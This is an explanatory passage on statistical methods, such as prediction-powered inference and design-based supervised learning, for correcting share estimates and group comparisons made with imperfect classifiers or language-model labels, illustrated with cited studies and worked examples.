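With λ = 0, the estimate is the labelled sample's average, and with λ = 1 it is the original method's estimate. The software sets λ to the weight that makes the estimate most precise, and the result is essentially never worse than either. For the second collection, the best weight is about 0.4, which gives a margin of ±9.4 points. The company would gain very little from its 10,000 predictions and could just as well report the share that staff found in the sample.

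### Unequal samples and explanations

Social scientists often want to explain a share as well as estimate it, such as by asking whether hate speech is more common among some groups of users than others. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) shows that small classification errors can invalidate such an analysis. In one simulation, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. This can happen because the errors are related to the characteristics under study.

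Their method, design-based supervised learning, gives every document a corrected value:

corrected value = prediction + (label − prediction) / chance of selection

The second part applies only to documents that people have labelled. If staff label 100 of 10,000 posts at random, each post has a 1% chance of selection, so every error they find counts 100 times. The classifier labelled 9,500 of all the posts A, and in the sample it labelled 55 more posts A than staff judged to be complaints. The corrected values add up to 9,500 − 55 × 100 = 4,000, which is again 40% of the posts.

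A single corrected value can fall far outside the range 0 to 1. For example, a post that was selected with probability 0.01 and that the classifier wrongly labelled A gets 1 − 1/0.01, or −99. But the values are correct on average, and researchers can use them in a regression in place of the unknown labels. Because the formula includes the chance of selection, staff can also sample some groups of posts more heavily than others, as in stratified sampling.

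The guarantee holds however biased the predictions are, as long as every document had a known, nonzero chance of being selected for labelling. Egami and colleagues note that this condition excludes cases where the target documents aren't yet available at the time of labelling. For example, a company that labelled a sample of this year's posts could not use it to guarantee an estimate for next year's.

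### Thirty to a hundred labelled searches

Divekar and Majumder (2026) used prediction-powered inference in *PRECISE* to evaluate a shopping app's search engine in India. Many customers typed Hindi words in Latin letters, and the developers wanted to know whether the results would improve if a language model rewrote the searches in English. Divekar and Majumder measured the share of top results that were relevant, not the share of documents in a class, but the correction works the same way.

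The team had only a few days for labelling before the launch. People judged the results of 100 searches, and a language model judged those of about 8,400 more. The method identified the better of two ways to rewrite the searches, and a later trial with real customers confirmed this.

In Divekar and Majumder's tests on public data with known answers, the gain in precision was modest. With 30 labelled searches alone, the standard error was 4.5 percentage points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements on another 3,000 searches lowered it to 3.7 points, about the same reduction as labelling 14 more searches. With 60,000 extra searches, it was 4.5 points again. With the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, the standard error ranged from 4.0 to 4.8 points. They also used the labelled searches to calibrate the language models' scores. If they then used the same searches to measure the models' errors, the method's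 guarantee is weaker.

### Totals and differences between groups

Enough labels for a reliable total may still be too few for a comparison. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* examined both totals and comparisons, using a classifier that detects 19 values, such as security and achievement, in sentences from party manifestos and news articles in nine languages.

The number of mentions of values that the classifier found depended heavily on the threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it found 39% too few, while at the one that gave the best macro-F1, it found 28% too many. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each value, so that the classifier found it as often as people had in a set of annotated documents. The total was then off by at most 1%. With only 50 annotated documents, it was typically still within about 5%.

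This worked because the new documents resembled the annotated ones. The annotators' figures, without any classifier, were almost as accurate. For individual languages, the total was off by 16.5% on average and by as much as 45%. A threshold set on the company's emails would have the same weakness on the forum.

Adjusted counts and the expectation-maximisation method got the overall total about right but exaggerated the differences between manifestos and news by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9. For one value, concern for others, the true difference was 10.2 percentage points, but an adjusted count gave 30.4. The adjusted count used the same error rates for both groups, although the classifier wrongly found this value in 8.1% of the manifesto sentences that lacked it and only 2.8% of such news sentences. As a result, it counted many of the extra false positives in manifestos as real cases.

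Prediction-powered inference, applied to each group with its own annotated documents, did better than counting when there were enough of those documents. With about 58 per language, it detected 86% of the clear differences between languages, compared with 49% for counting. With about 22, it detected 60%, compared with 51% for counting, and with only about 6 it did worse than counting. The study therefore recommends at least 20 or so annotated documents from each group.

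But those documents were long. Twenty-two of them contained more than 600 sentences, each with its own labels, while a forum post gets only one label. If the company labelled 20 posts about each of two products and about 40% of each were complaints, the difference between the two complaint rates would have a margin of error of around 30 percentage points.
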